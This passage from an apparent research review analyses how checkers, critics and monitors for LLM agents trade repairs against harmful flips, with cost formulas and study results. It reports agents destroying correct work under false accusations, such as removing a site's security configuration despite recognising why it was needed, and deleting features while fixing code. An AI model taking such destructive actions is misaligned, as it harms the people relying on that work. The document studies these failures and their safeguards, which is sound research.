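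These are gains in average scores, which could include right figures that became wrong. A checker with evidence can still raise false alarms, as the second look at medical images in *Verification Mirage* showed. The risk in *VeriHarness* is greatest where all ten attempts agree, because most of those claims are right. On one set of tasks, graders judged 34% of the values shared by all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to be wrong, which leaves 66% right. Challenging these shared values corrects more values than it spoils only if the checker's repair rate is at least about twice its harm rate.

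## How much correct work do checkers destroy when the system is an agent?

An agent may take many actions before it has an answer to check, and those actions can change files or running services. This gives a checker new ways to do harm. It can interrupt a run that would have succeeded, or lead the agent to undo finished, correct work, and that damage stays in the files or the service.

Interruptions are harder to score than changed answers because nobody can see how the interrupted run would have ended. Researchers therefore run each task with and without the checker. A disruption is a task that succeeds without the checker and fails with it, and a recovery is the reverse. The disruption and recovery rates correspond to the harm and repair rates, but two runs of an agent can also differ by chance, so the checker may not have caused every disruption or recovery.

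The simplest interruption is to stop the run, and a false alarm then loses the work even without a faulty revision. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to stop coding agents that seemed to be failing. It saved 34% of the tokens but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs, in which the monitor stopped three of 22 successes and 29 of 98 failures. With only 22 successes, the 95% interval for that 13.6% would run from about 5% to 33%.

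### An accurate critic that lowers success

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that lets the run continue. The critic is a small language model that reads an agent's run so far and estimates the probability that the run will fail. On tasks held out from its training, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it would give a higher failure score to a randomly chosen sample from a failing run than to one from a successful run. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. By comparison, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that no model judge exceeded 0.65 at spotting agents' false claims of success on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

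When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place but told the agent that it might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. The researchers tested each method with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence, making four versions in total. Each task allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

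The tasks came from HotPotQA, GAIA (which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research) and ALFWorld (which simulates household chores). The last column gives the range over the four versions.

| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
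| GAIA (30) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 fell by about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful version. Much of that loss came from runs that never produced an answer, which rose from 3.3% to 46.1% of all runs. In one example from the paper, Qwen-3-8B immediately identified which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*. The critic then intervened, the agent started searching, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without giving the answer.

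The best result was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, or about six more tasks out of 202. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 but treat the gain as only an indication of direction. The gain came from the best of four versions, so if 0.014 is the uncorrected value, the paper's correction for multiple comparisons would raise it to 0.056. The other two agents' scores on ALFWorld changed by about a point either way, well within the noise.

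The critic had never seen ALFWorld in training, and its AUROC of 0.94 comes from HotPotQA and GAIA, where its interventions did harm.

### Why good predictions didn't help

To separate the critic's judgement from the effect of interrupting, the researchers also interrupted Qwen-3-8B at random on HotPotQA, using rollback. Interrupting 20% of steps reduced success from 57.0% to 48.3%, and interrupting half of them reduced it to 41.7%. Success was 49.0% with random interruptions at the critic's rate and 51.0% with the critic, so the critic's choice of when to intervene recovered about two of the eight points lost to random interruption. (The main results give 54.7% for the same critic setting, so these differences are uncertain by several points.) Success stayed below 57% at all six thresholds tested between 0.4 and 0.9, and a critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than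 the original 0.6-billion-parameter critic.

One set of runs by Qwen-3-8B suggests why such an accurate critic did little better than chance. Without the critic, the agent succeeded on 58 of 100 tasks. With it, 78 tasks had three or more interventions. Even if those 78 included all 42 tasks that the agent failed without the critic, the other 36 must be tasks it had completed on its own. AUROC measures only how the critic ranks runs, so a success can rank below most failures and still exceed the threshold for intervening. An intervention can also send the agent down a worse path, which triggers more interventions.

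Every disruption was on a task that the agent, left alone, solved by step 1 (counting from step 0). The agent often had the right answer immediately and abandoned it after a rollback or warning. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not intervening before step 2, and estimate that this would recover two or three points.

That advice is reasonable for tasks like these, but the evidence for it is mixed. A rule that allowed interventions only after step 5 still left success on HotPotQA at 53.0%, four points below the baseline, although it could not have interrupted any run that finished by step 1. Chance may explain the gap. On ALFWorld, the same kind of rule removed Qwen-3-8B's gain. Early checks may also be needed to catch faults before they do damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that faults usually entered early. In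 about a third of the runs, the fault was detected, but the response never removed the bad state that the fault had created. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how many good runs an early check would disrupt.

Even perfect prediction would have helped only a little. If the critic had intervened only on HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, rollback would have raised success by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. A correct prediction of failure doesn't give the agent a better action to take. More detailed warnings had mixed results. When the agent's own model wrote the warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

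### How many disruptions were chance?

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of disruptions. The gain from perfect prediction equals the number of recoveries, and subtracting the actual change in success from that gain gives the number of disruptions. Vasudev and colleagues also calculate the success rate from always picking the better of two attempts. If both attempts ran without the critic, as the description suggests, the gain over a single attempt shows how many tasks fail on the first run and succeed on the second. About as many should go from success to failure.

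| Per 100 HotPotQA tasks | Recoveries with rollback | Disruptions with rollback | Changes in each direction between plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4 | 30 | 11 |

For Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7, chance could account for all the disruptions, though a smaller analysis in the appendix implies about five changes by chance for Qwen-3-8B, which would explain half of its disruptions. MiniMax-M2.1 had nearly three times as many disruptions as chance would produce, so the harm is clear for that agent.

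The paper's own figures for disruptions and recoveries are less consistent. It gives MiniMax-M2.1 a ratio of 7.3 disruptions to each recovery, close to the 30 to 4 above. But a table combining HotPotQA and GAIA lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which would have left success almost unchanged. For GLM-4.7, the same table lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would have raised success, but no version of the critic raised it on either set of tasks. These counts can't come from the runs that produced the success rates, so the disruption rates calculated from them (15% to 35%) are a poor basis for predicting what a critic will do.

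### Can a pilot of 50 tasks decide?

Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing a critic on 50 to 100 tasks before adopting it. They suggest running the tasks with and without the critic to estimate the recovery rate *r* and the disruption rate *d*, then adopting the critic only if the agent's failure rate is comfortably above *d* / (*r* + *d*). This threshold is the earlier break-even formula, written in terms of the failure rate instead of the success rate.

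A failure rate above that threshold means that recoveries outnumber disruptions. The pilot therefore passes whenever more tasks succeed with the critic than without it, which can be checked without calculating the two rates.

In the ALFWorld pilot, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 10.7% of 50 tasks, or about five per run. The estimated disruption rate was 56% and the recovery rate 12%, so the critic would be expected to help only if the failure rate exceeded a threshold of 82%. The failure rate was 89%, so the pilot results favoured using the critic.

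These percentages are consistent with three runs totaling 16 successes and 134 failures, in which the critic disrupted nine of the successes and recovered 16 of the failures. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the disruption rate runs from about 33% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the three runs used the same tasks. A split at least as uneven as 16 recoveries to nine disruptions would also occur about 23% of the time in 25 fair coin tosses.

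The pilot also doesn't show how many of the nine disruptions the critic caused. When an agent succeeds so rarely, many of its successes may be luck. If all 50 tasks were equally hard, a second plain run would fail on 89% of the tasks that the first run solved. Chance changes tend to cancel out in the comparison of totals, so they don't bias the decision, but they make it much less certain.

Rollback raised scores on the full ALFWorld test, as it had in the pilot, but by less. In the pilot it gained 4.7 points from a baseline of 10.7%. On all 202 tasks it gained 1.1 or 2.1 points from a baseline of 5.8%, depending on whether the scores were adjusted.

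A 50-task pilot can detect a critic that does great harm, but it is too small to establish that a critic helps slightly. If MiniMax-M2.1 lost 15 of 50 HotPotQA tasks and recovered two, as the rates above imply, chance would be a very unlikely explanation (p-value about 0.002). But a team would need about 600 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.7 points, if outcomes changed as often as in the ALFWorld pilot.

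The paper also advises against intervening when *d* / *r* is above 1. With the pilot's rates, the ratio is 0.56 / 0.12, or nearly 5, which would rule out the critic in the one case where it seemed to help. The paper says the ratio is below 1 on ALFWorld, but that is true only of the counts (nine disruptions to 16 recoveries).

### Old reports and needless edits

A checker's report can be accurate when it is written and still do harm if the agent has since changed the file. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested this with correct programs for 27 small Python tasks. They gave Qwen2.5-14B each program five times with each kind of feedback, and the model could return the program unchanged.

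| Feedback | Correct programs broken (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Test report on the current program | 4 |
| A note that no test result was available | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a test report | 17 |
| Failure report on an earlier, wrong version | 34 |

The agent broke 30 more programs when given the outdated report than when given the current one. But it also broke 17 when given neutral text, so up to half of the damage from outdated reports might have occurred without any mention of a failure. The difference between outdated reports and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In runs with a smaller model, one program was supposed to shift each letter by four places in the alphabet. An earlier version had shifted them by 12, and in all five runs the report on that version led the model to change the shift back to 12.

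Agents also edit good code when nobody has reported a fault. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked three Claude models to review five proposed code changes and fix any problems. None of the changes contained defects. Each model had 25 runs. Haiku 4.5 edited code in 16 of its runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in all 25. Fable 5.1, the largest of the three, edited code in 20 and removed the newly added feature in the other five.

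Most of these edits were needless, but that doesn't make them harmful, and Wynter didn't test whether the edited code still worked. The five removals are much clearer damage. When the agents instead had to fix whatever an outside checker reported, and it reported nothing, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. The change of instruction may explain this as well as the checker does. (Wynter's company sells the checker.)

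An agent can also destroy good work while fixing a real defect. On changes that did contain defects, Fable 5.1 working alone removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. A score based only on whether the defect is gone would count these removals as repairs.

### Finished work under a false accusation

The largest test of damage to finished work is CAVE-Bench, which Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent inherits correct work or completes it itself, then receives a false claim from within the workflow that this work caused a later problem, with no instructions for fixing it. The files contain reasons for the existing work, but the facts that would disprove the claim are in outside systems that the agent can't reach. The right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

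The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model read and edit files and run commands. The share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure severity, the researchers choose in advance a set of ordinary later events that all succeed when the correct work is in place. After the agent finishes, a program replays these events on the work it left. Severity is the share that fail, so a harmless rewrite scores 0 and complete failure scores 1. One task concerns code that divides sums of money without losing a cent. Its replay makes 12 equal divisions and 5 weighted ones. Breaking only the weighted divisions gives a severity of 5/17, or 0.29, and breaking only the equal ones gives 12/17, or 0.71.

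Damage was usually severe when it occurred. Dividing each model's average severity over all runs by its share of damaging runs gives the average severity of a damaging run. This was about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 and between 0.68 and 0.84 for the other 13 models. The measure gives every event equal weight and depends on which events the researchers chose. It doesn't account for a failure's cost or duration.

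An agent can damage correct work even when it recognises the reasons to keep it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that a website had no replacement security certificate and that removing the current one's configuration would disable secure connections, but it removed the configuration anyway. MiniMax-M2.7 damaged the work in 19% of the runs in which it correctly cited the evidence for keeping it. When agents had just completed and verified the work themselves, average severity was only about one point lower on a 100-point scale than when they had inherited it.

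How much damage a model did also depended on the software it ran in. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a similar program. MiniMax-M3 did more damage in Claude Code than in any of the three alternatives, so no program was safest for every model.

These percentages don't show how often damage occurs in ordinary use, and neither do those in *Who Flips?*, where every right answer faced an argument against it. The main results also lack matched runs with a neutral follow-up message. Wynter's results suggest that some agents would have changed correct work after a neutral message too.

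### What the safeguards achieved

Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four such programs. The evidence rule is an instruction to the agent not to delete or reverse verified work without new, independently checkable evidence in the workspace. The irreversible-action gate is an acceptance rule that enforces a similar condition in software. It blocks a destructive command until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time. The third safeguard blocks destructive commands only when the recent record suggests that the agent has accepted false blame or ignored evidence.

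| Safeguard | Runs that damaged work | Average severity over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 0.34 |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 0.11 |
| Irreversible-action gate | 11.9% | 0.10 |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 10.8% | 0.09 |

All three prevented most of the damage. The written rule, which is the easiest to add, did nearly as well as the software.

But the benchmark can't show the downside of caution. Every accusation in it is false, so an agent that refused every change would have a perfect record. The agent can never find the evidence that would settle an accusation. That is often true in real work too, but there some accusations are justified, and a rule requiring evidence from the workspace would also protect faulty work. Mao and colleagues didn't test justified accusations, so the number of repairs these safeguards would block is unknown.

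Gao and colleagues tested a guard that accepted a program change only if it passed an extra set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. Among 135 runs that started with a correct program, the guard reduced the number that ended with a broken program from 13 to zero. It also reduced the number of repairs from 100 to 93 among the 135 runs that started with a wrong program. The number of runs that ended with a correct program therefore rose from 222 to 228 of 270. However, all 13 losses without the guard came from three tasks, so a different choice of tasks could easily reverse the result.

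### When the agent can check the facts

In *When Tools Lie* (2026), Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested agents that could usually check a doubtful result themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 31 math problems with tools such as a calculator. In some trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. One version of the system required the agent to review its reasoning and tool results before finalizing its answer.

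When tools returned corrupted results, the required review raised accuracy to 100% for both models, from 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the results were correct, each model wrongly rejected a tool's output in one of 31 trials, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Neither false alarm turned a right answer into a wrong one, and accuracy stayed at 100% on the trials the researchers could grade.

A required check can therefore repair many errors without visible harm. But two false alarms are far too few to show that false alarms are usually harmless, and with no flips in 31 trials, the harm rate for each model could still be nearly 10%. The problems were also easy enough for the agents to solve without the tools. The corruption affected only one call, so the agents could get the correct value by repeating it, as they did in 11 of the 55 corrupted trials with a required review.

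This is almost the opposite of CAVE-Bench, where the agent could not check whether the accusation was true. The contrast fits the earlier evidence that rechecking an answer is safer when the model has something to test it against. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, and neither covers the common case in which an agent could settle the question only with considerable effort.

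## How much does a flip cost, and when is a check worth it?

So far we have calculated break-even points as if a repair and a harmful flip were equally important and the check were free, which is rarely realistic. A check is worth running if the value of its repairs exceeds the combined cost of its harmful flips and of running it. To compare these, we need to measure all three in the same unit, such as dollars.

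Let *G* be the gain from one repair, *D* the loss from one harmful flip and *c* the cost of one check. A check turns a share (1 − *a*)*r* of all answers right and a share *ah* wrong, so the average value of checking an answer is

(1 − *a*)*rG* − *ahD* − *c*

The middle term, *ahD*, is the expected damage, which here covers only the losses from answers that a check has made wrong. *Damage Distributions*, a guide to estimating the risks of AI agents, uses "expected damage" more broadly, for the chance that an agent fails multiplied by the average loss when it does. In its example, an agent has a 2% chance of deploying faulty code and the average loss when it does is about $12,000, so the expected damage is about $240 per deployment.

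Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 90% of them right. The check repairs 40% of the wrong answers and flips 3% of the right ones. A repair gains $10, a flip loses $10, and each check costs 5 cents.

| | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 40 of 100 wrong answers | +$400 |
| Harmful flips | 27 of 900 right answers | −$270 |
| Checks | 1,000 | −$50 |
| Net | | +$80 |

The flips cost more than five times as much as the checks. Someone who counted only the repairs and the cost of checking would expect a gain of $350.

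Small changes in the assumptions can also erase the $80 gain. It disappears if a flip costs $13 instead of $10. If a flip still costs $10 but the model starts with 95% of its answers right, the same check makes 20 repairs and about 28.5 flips, and loses $135. The next table changes one quantity at a time and shows where the net gain reaches zero.

| Quantity | In the example | Net gain is zero at |
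|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 90% | 91.9% |
| Repair rate | 40% | 32% |
| Harm rate | 3% | 3.9% |
| Gain from a repair | $10 | $8 |
| Loss from a flip | $10 | $12.96 |
| Cost of a check | $0.05 | $0.13 |

The check would no longer be worth running if the model's accuracy rose by two points, whereas the cost of the check would have to more than double to have the same effect.

### The price ratio

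Dividing the formula by *G* removes the dollars from the first two terms:

(1 − *a*)*r* − λ*ah* − *c*/*G*

Here λ is the ratio *D*/*G*, the number of repairs needed to make up for one flip. Zhang gives a matching formula for a system that checks only some answers. Its utility is the share of answers that the system checks and repairs, minus λ times the share that it checks and flips, minus η times the average computation used for the extra revisions, where η is the weight given to computation. Zhang's experiments cover only λ = 1 and η = 0, where the utility equals the change in accuracy, and the paper leaves other values of λ to future work.

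If we ignore compute, a check breaks even when λ equals the number of repairs per flip, so it's easy to try other values of λ on published results. Dip and colleagues report accuracy and flips for Qwen3-4B, and adding the flips to the change in accuracy gives the repairs. The last column is calculated from their rates and isn't in their paper.

| Check on every answer | Repairs per 1,000 answers | Flips per 1,000 answers | Break-even λ |
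|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, continue and revise | 166 | 36 | 4.6 |
| MATH500, run specific tests | 187 | 22 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K, run specific tests | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, run specific tests | 18 | 59 | 0.3 |

On MATH500, running specific tests on every answer is worthwhile unless the harm from a flip is more than about 8.5 times the benefit of a repair. On CommonsenseQA, it is worthwhile only if the harm is less than a third of the benefit.

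The break-even ratio of 8.5 comes almost entirely from answers that the token limit had cut short. Among the finished answers, there were at most five repairs to six flips, so the ratio was no more than about 0.8. An operator with a longer token limit should therefore expect a ratio nearer 0.8 than 8.5.

The same division works for Zhang's published transition counts. The break-even λ is 8.7 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, 2.4 for OLMo-3.1-32B on BoolQ and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ. A team that considers a flip three times as harmful as a repair is helpful would keep the first check and drop the other two, even though OLMo's accuracy rose.

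### Should a flip cost more than an error left alone?

A wrong answer does the same harm to someone who sees only the final answer, whether the first attempt or the check produced it. A company that files a wrong tax figure pays the same penalty either way. On this view, a flip does as much harm as a repair does good, so λ is 1. With a higher λ, we would reject some checks that reduce the total number of wrong answers.

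The main moral argument for a higher λ is that the operator caused the flip. Without the check, the affected user would have had a right answer, and the users who gain from repairs are usually different people. Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. However, the operator also chose to deploy the model that made the original mistakes and so shares responsibility for them, which seems to make this distinction much weaker than it would be for a bystander.

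One better practical reason is that changing an answer people have already seen or used can force them to undo other work. Another is that flips may fall on different questions from repairs. A model's right answers tend to be on easier questions, where users may be less likely to look twice, so an error there could spread further. But users may also spot mistakes on easy questions more easily.

Sometimes λ should be well below 1. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that inspects an agent's command before it runs. For a command using the search tool grep, the program confirms that grep is installed, that the command is well formed and that grep supports each option used. If the program wrongly refuses a valid command, the agent is told and can try again, whereas the damage from a bad command that gets through may be impossible to undo. A few needless refusals are therefore acceptable,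 though a program that refused every command would leave the agent unable to work.

If nobody uses the first answer before the check finishes, λ = 1 is a sensible starting point. An operator who chooses another value should be able to name the consequence that justifies it.

### What to include in the loss

*D* is an average over flips, and it can be very different from a typical case. In the faulty-code example from *Damage Distributions*, the median loss is about $7,000, but rare expensive failures raise the mean to about $10,800. (The stated mean is $12,000, a little more than the example's two distributions give when combined.) Using the median would understate the expected damage by about a third.

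For agents, the severity of a flip can help to estimate *D*. CAVE-Bench uses replays to measure severity as the share of later events that fail after an agent has damaged correct work. If complete failure would cost $100 and the average flip makes 70% of those events fail, *D* is about $70, assuming the events matter equally.

Even a small chance of permanent damage can account for most of the average loss per flip. Suppose people catch 98% of flips in time and correct them for $10 each, but the other 2% each cause a permanent loss of $500. The average loss per flip is then 0.98 × $10 + 0.02 × $500, or $19.80. In the example with 1,000 answers, the expected damage rises from $270 to about $535, and the gain of $80 becomes a loss of about $185.

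It also matters which answers flip. Suppose that 90 of the 900 right answers would cost $55 each if they flipped and the other 810 would cost $5 each. The average is still $10, so 27 flips spread evenly would do $270 of damage. But if nine of the flips are $55 answers and 18 are $5 answers, the damage is $585, and checking loses $235. An operator can't see this from the average harm rate and the average value of an answer, so an operator with a few very valuable answers should measure the harm rate on those separately.

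Then there is false assurance. People may rely more heavily on an answer because it has passed a check, which makes any remaining error more expensive. This applies to missed errors and failed repairs as well as to flips, so it belongs in a term of its own. If *F* is the extra loss from each wrong answer that carries the label "checked", the cost per answer is

*F*[(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *ah*]

The example ends with 87 wrong answers, 60 that were wrong all along and 27 flips. If false assurance costs $1 per wrong answer (*F* = $1), the total is $87, which turns the $80 gain into a $7 loss. But if the label spares users 10 cents' worth of their own checking on each of the 913 right answers, it saves about $91. So whether the label helps depends on how it changes people's behaviour, which a test of the checker alone can't measure.

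### How precisely do we need to know the harm rate?

The example assumes a harm rate of exactly 3%. If that figure came from a pilot with six flips among 200 right answers, the 95% Wilson interval would be 1.4% to 6.4%. Over that range, the result for 1,000 answers goes from a gain of about $226 to a loss of about $225, so the pilot would not be enough to decide whether to use the check.

With 60 flips among 2,000 right answers, the interval narrows to between 2.3% and 3.8%. The result then ranges from about $4 to $140, so the check probably pays for itself, but only just. This range assumes that every other quantity is known exactly, which is never true.

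Zhang's interval for Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate on GSM8K puts the break-even λ between 6.8 and 11.7, if repairs are held at their measured value. That range is quite wide, but it doesn't affect the decision of a team that sets λ at 2, which is well below it. A team that sets λ at 8 is inside the range and would need more data to decide.

The value of a check falls linearly as *h* rises, so an operator who must decide now and cares only about the average result needs only the best guess of *h*. The width of the interval indicates how much it could help to measure *h* more precisely before deciding. An operator who can't tolerate a large loss has reason to use the upper end of the interval instead of the best guess.

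### What does the check itself cost?

The cost of a check depends partly on how many answers it rejects. In Elimelech and colleagues' tests on symbolic mathematics, the program takes only 22 to 25 milliseconds to test an equation. Most of the added cost comes from the model revising its reasoning after a rejection. So *c* is roughly the cost of checking an answer plus the share of answers rejected times the cost of a revision.

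Suppose a verdict costs 2 cents and a revision 20 cents, and the checker rejects 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. In the example of 1,000 answers, it rejects 90 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The verdicts cost $20 and the revisions $30, which gives the average of 5 cents per answer used earlier. Three-fifths of the revision money goes to answers that were already right. Some of the rest is also wasted, because revision doesn't always fix a wrong answer. When Elimelech and colleagues' program intervened on wrong answers in which it had found a bad equation, only 21% to 51% came out right, depending on the model.

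*The Verifier Tax* (2026) compares agents with and without a planning and verification system that can block an action and require a revision. The system multiplied the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, because every later call had to process a longer record. Token use can also vary widely between runs. With GLM-4-9B, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens used at least 355,000 each.

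Paying more for a check doesn't reliably reduce false alarms. In the citation tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 cost the most per reference of any single model but had a middling false-alarm rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the cheapest and had the second-lowest rate. Simple rule-based programs cost about a hundredth as much as the models. Kim and colleagues conclude that model checks are worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where people will filter out the false alarms.

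For short questions, computing often costs less than the flips. Dip and colleagues use an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens. At that price, running specific tests on 1,000 MATH500 answers costs about $1.90 and causes 22 flips, so the flips cost more than the computing if each one costs more than about 9 cents. Checking costs far more on long office tasks. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang and colleagues spent $1.44 per task to choose among ten attempts with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing with either model raised the average score by about four points, so a gain equal to the full score on one task cost roughly $36 with Gemini and $98 with Claude.

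The formula compares checking with doing nothing, so a check can have a positive value and still be a worse use of money than an alternative, such as a longer first attempt. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B reached about the same accuracy with either method, but used 8,125 tokens per problem with the check and 5,124 with the longer first attempt.

### Can a check pay for itself?

A check might even reduce the total bill if it steers an agent away from long detours. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SWE-VERIFIER* how much shorter a run would have to be. Their small verifier model scores a coding agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier chooses one.

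Let *x* and *y* be the input and output costs of a normal run, *v* the share of steps checked, *n* the number of candidate actions at a checked step and *z* the fraction by which checking shortens the run. The cost with checking is about

(1 − *z*){*x*[1 + α*v*(*n* − 1)] + *y*[1 + *v*(*n* − 1)] + *v*(*x* + β*y*)} + the cost of choosing which steps to check

Here α is the price of rereading stored input relative to new input, and β is the cost of the verifier's output relative to the agent's. The first two terms in the braces pay for the agent's actions, including the extra candidates, and the third pays for judging them. Zou and colleagues set input costs at four times output costs, α at 0.2 and β at 2. With three candidates, the run must become this much shorter to cost no more than before:

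| Steps checked | If the agent's own model judges | If a local verifier judges for free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 3% |
| 15% | 22% | 10% |
| 100% | 66% | 42% |

In the main tests, checking every step shortened runs the most, by 17% for one agent and 19% for another, but this saved far less than the checks cost. The best-performing version checked about 3.5% of steps and barely changed run length. It raised MiniMax-M2.7's task completion rate from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost.

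Spending an extra 9% on every run to complete 1.73 more tasks per hundred is still worthwhile if a completed task is worth more than about 5.2 times the cost of a run. For the second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the threshold is about 7.8 times. Both gains exceed the reported margins on the completion rates, which range from 0.5 to 1.4 points, but both cost figures treat the local verifier as free. When MiniMax-M2.7 instead judged its own candidates at every step, the cost rose to 3.35 times the original and it completed slightly fewer tasks.

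Zou and colleagues' formula prices only computing. Their completion rates also give recoveries and disruptions equal weight, which sets λ at 1. A net gain of 1.7 tasks could come from two recoveries and 0.3 disruptions, or from ten recoveries and 8.3 disruptions. In the second case, the check would stop being worthwhile at a λ of about 1.2, even if computing were free.

### Models that leave out the flips

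Some cost models have no way to represent a check that spoils good work. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, study a chain of agents in which each passes its work to the next. The expected cost of one stage is

cost of the check + *L*[*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)μ]

A stronger check is worth buying if its extra cost is no more than *L*(1 − *g*)μ times the increase in ρ, the share of corrupted inputs that the check catches. Here *L* is the loss from a corrupted piece of work, *g* is the chance that the stage makes a new error, and μ is the chance that its input is already corrupted. In this model, a check can never corrupt a clean input.

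In the losing version of the example, 5% of answers are wrong. With *g* set to zero, *L* to $10 and ρ to 40%, a check is worth 20 cents under the rule. It costs 5 cents, so checking is worthwhile under the rule, with a predicted gain of $150 on 1,000 answers. If the check also corrupts 3% of clean inputs, it does 28.5 cents of damage per answer, and the gain becomes the loss of $135 found earlier.

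The gap can build up along a chain. In Anand and Singh's model, if each stage makes new errors 2% of the time and catches 80% of corrupted inputs, the share of corrupted work settles at about 2.5%. If each check also spoils 3% of clean inputs, which the model leaves out, the share rises to about 5.9%. Leaving out flips was reasonable for studying how to choose among checks when one may have silently become less reliable, but following their rule would lead to too much checking wherever checks can do harm. They also state that their simulations are not evidence about deployed systems.

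*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) has a similar gap in its cost formula. The paper covers rules for agents, some of which a program can enforce with little compute while others need a model's judgement. The formula counts the model's tokens and the violations that the program misses because it was given a rule it can't decide. When Claude Sonnet sorted regulatory rules, about one in nine of those it marked as suitable for a program were not. The formula omits the cost of wrongly blocking a permitted action, so it too can understate the cost of automatic checking.

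### When a false alarm only costs another attempt

If the system discards a rejected answer and generates a new one, a false alarm mostly wastes time and tokens. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resources used by a system that keeps trying until its verifier accepts an answer.

Suppose that an attempt is wrong with probability ε, and that the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability *p* and rejects right ones with probability *f*. With one verdict per attempt, the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt is

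*s* = (1 − ε)(1 − *f*) + ε*p*

The system therefore needs 1/*s* attempts on average, and a fraction ε*p*/*s* of the accepted answers is wrong. If a verdict costs *k* times as much as an attempt, the total cost averages that of (1 + *k*)/*s* attempts.

Zhao and colleagues measured ε at 4.9% and *k* at 0.874 for GPT-6 Astra on steps of modular arithmetic. The next table combines those figures with the assumption that the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers.

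| Right answers rejected | Cost per accepted answer, in attempts | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.95 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.16 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 3.86 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 9.37 | 4.9% |

Without a verifier, each answer would take one attempt and 4.9% would be wrong. A false-alarm rate of 10% adds about a fifth of an attempt per answer and hardly changes the error rate. A harmful flip occurs when the verifier rejects a right answer and then accepts a wrong one, which here happens to only about 0.1% of the answers that start out right. In the last row, the verifier rejects right and wrong answers equally often, so the system makes more than nine attempts per answer without reducing errors.

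These results require that attempts are independent and that the verifier treats all right answers alike, so they don't cover a verifier that keeps rejecting the same right answer. The assumption of a single error rate also fits the data poorly. When Zhao and colleagues sampled repeated answers, the error rate varied sharply between points in a chain of calculations.

If each step depends on the one before, the system can save verdicts by checking several steps together and redoing the whole group if the check fails. For *n* steps in groups of *m*, with a perfect verifier, the expected cost is

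(*n*/*m*)(*m* + *k*)(1 − ε)^(−*m*)

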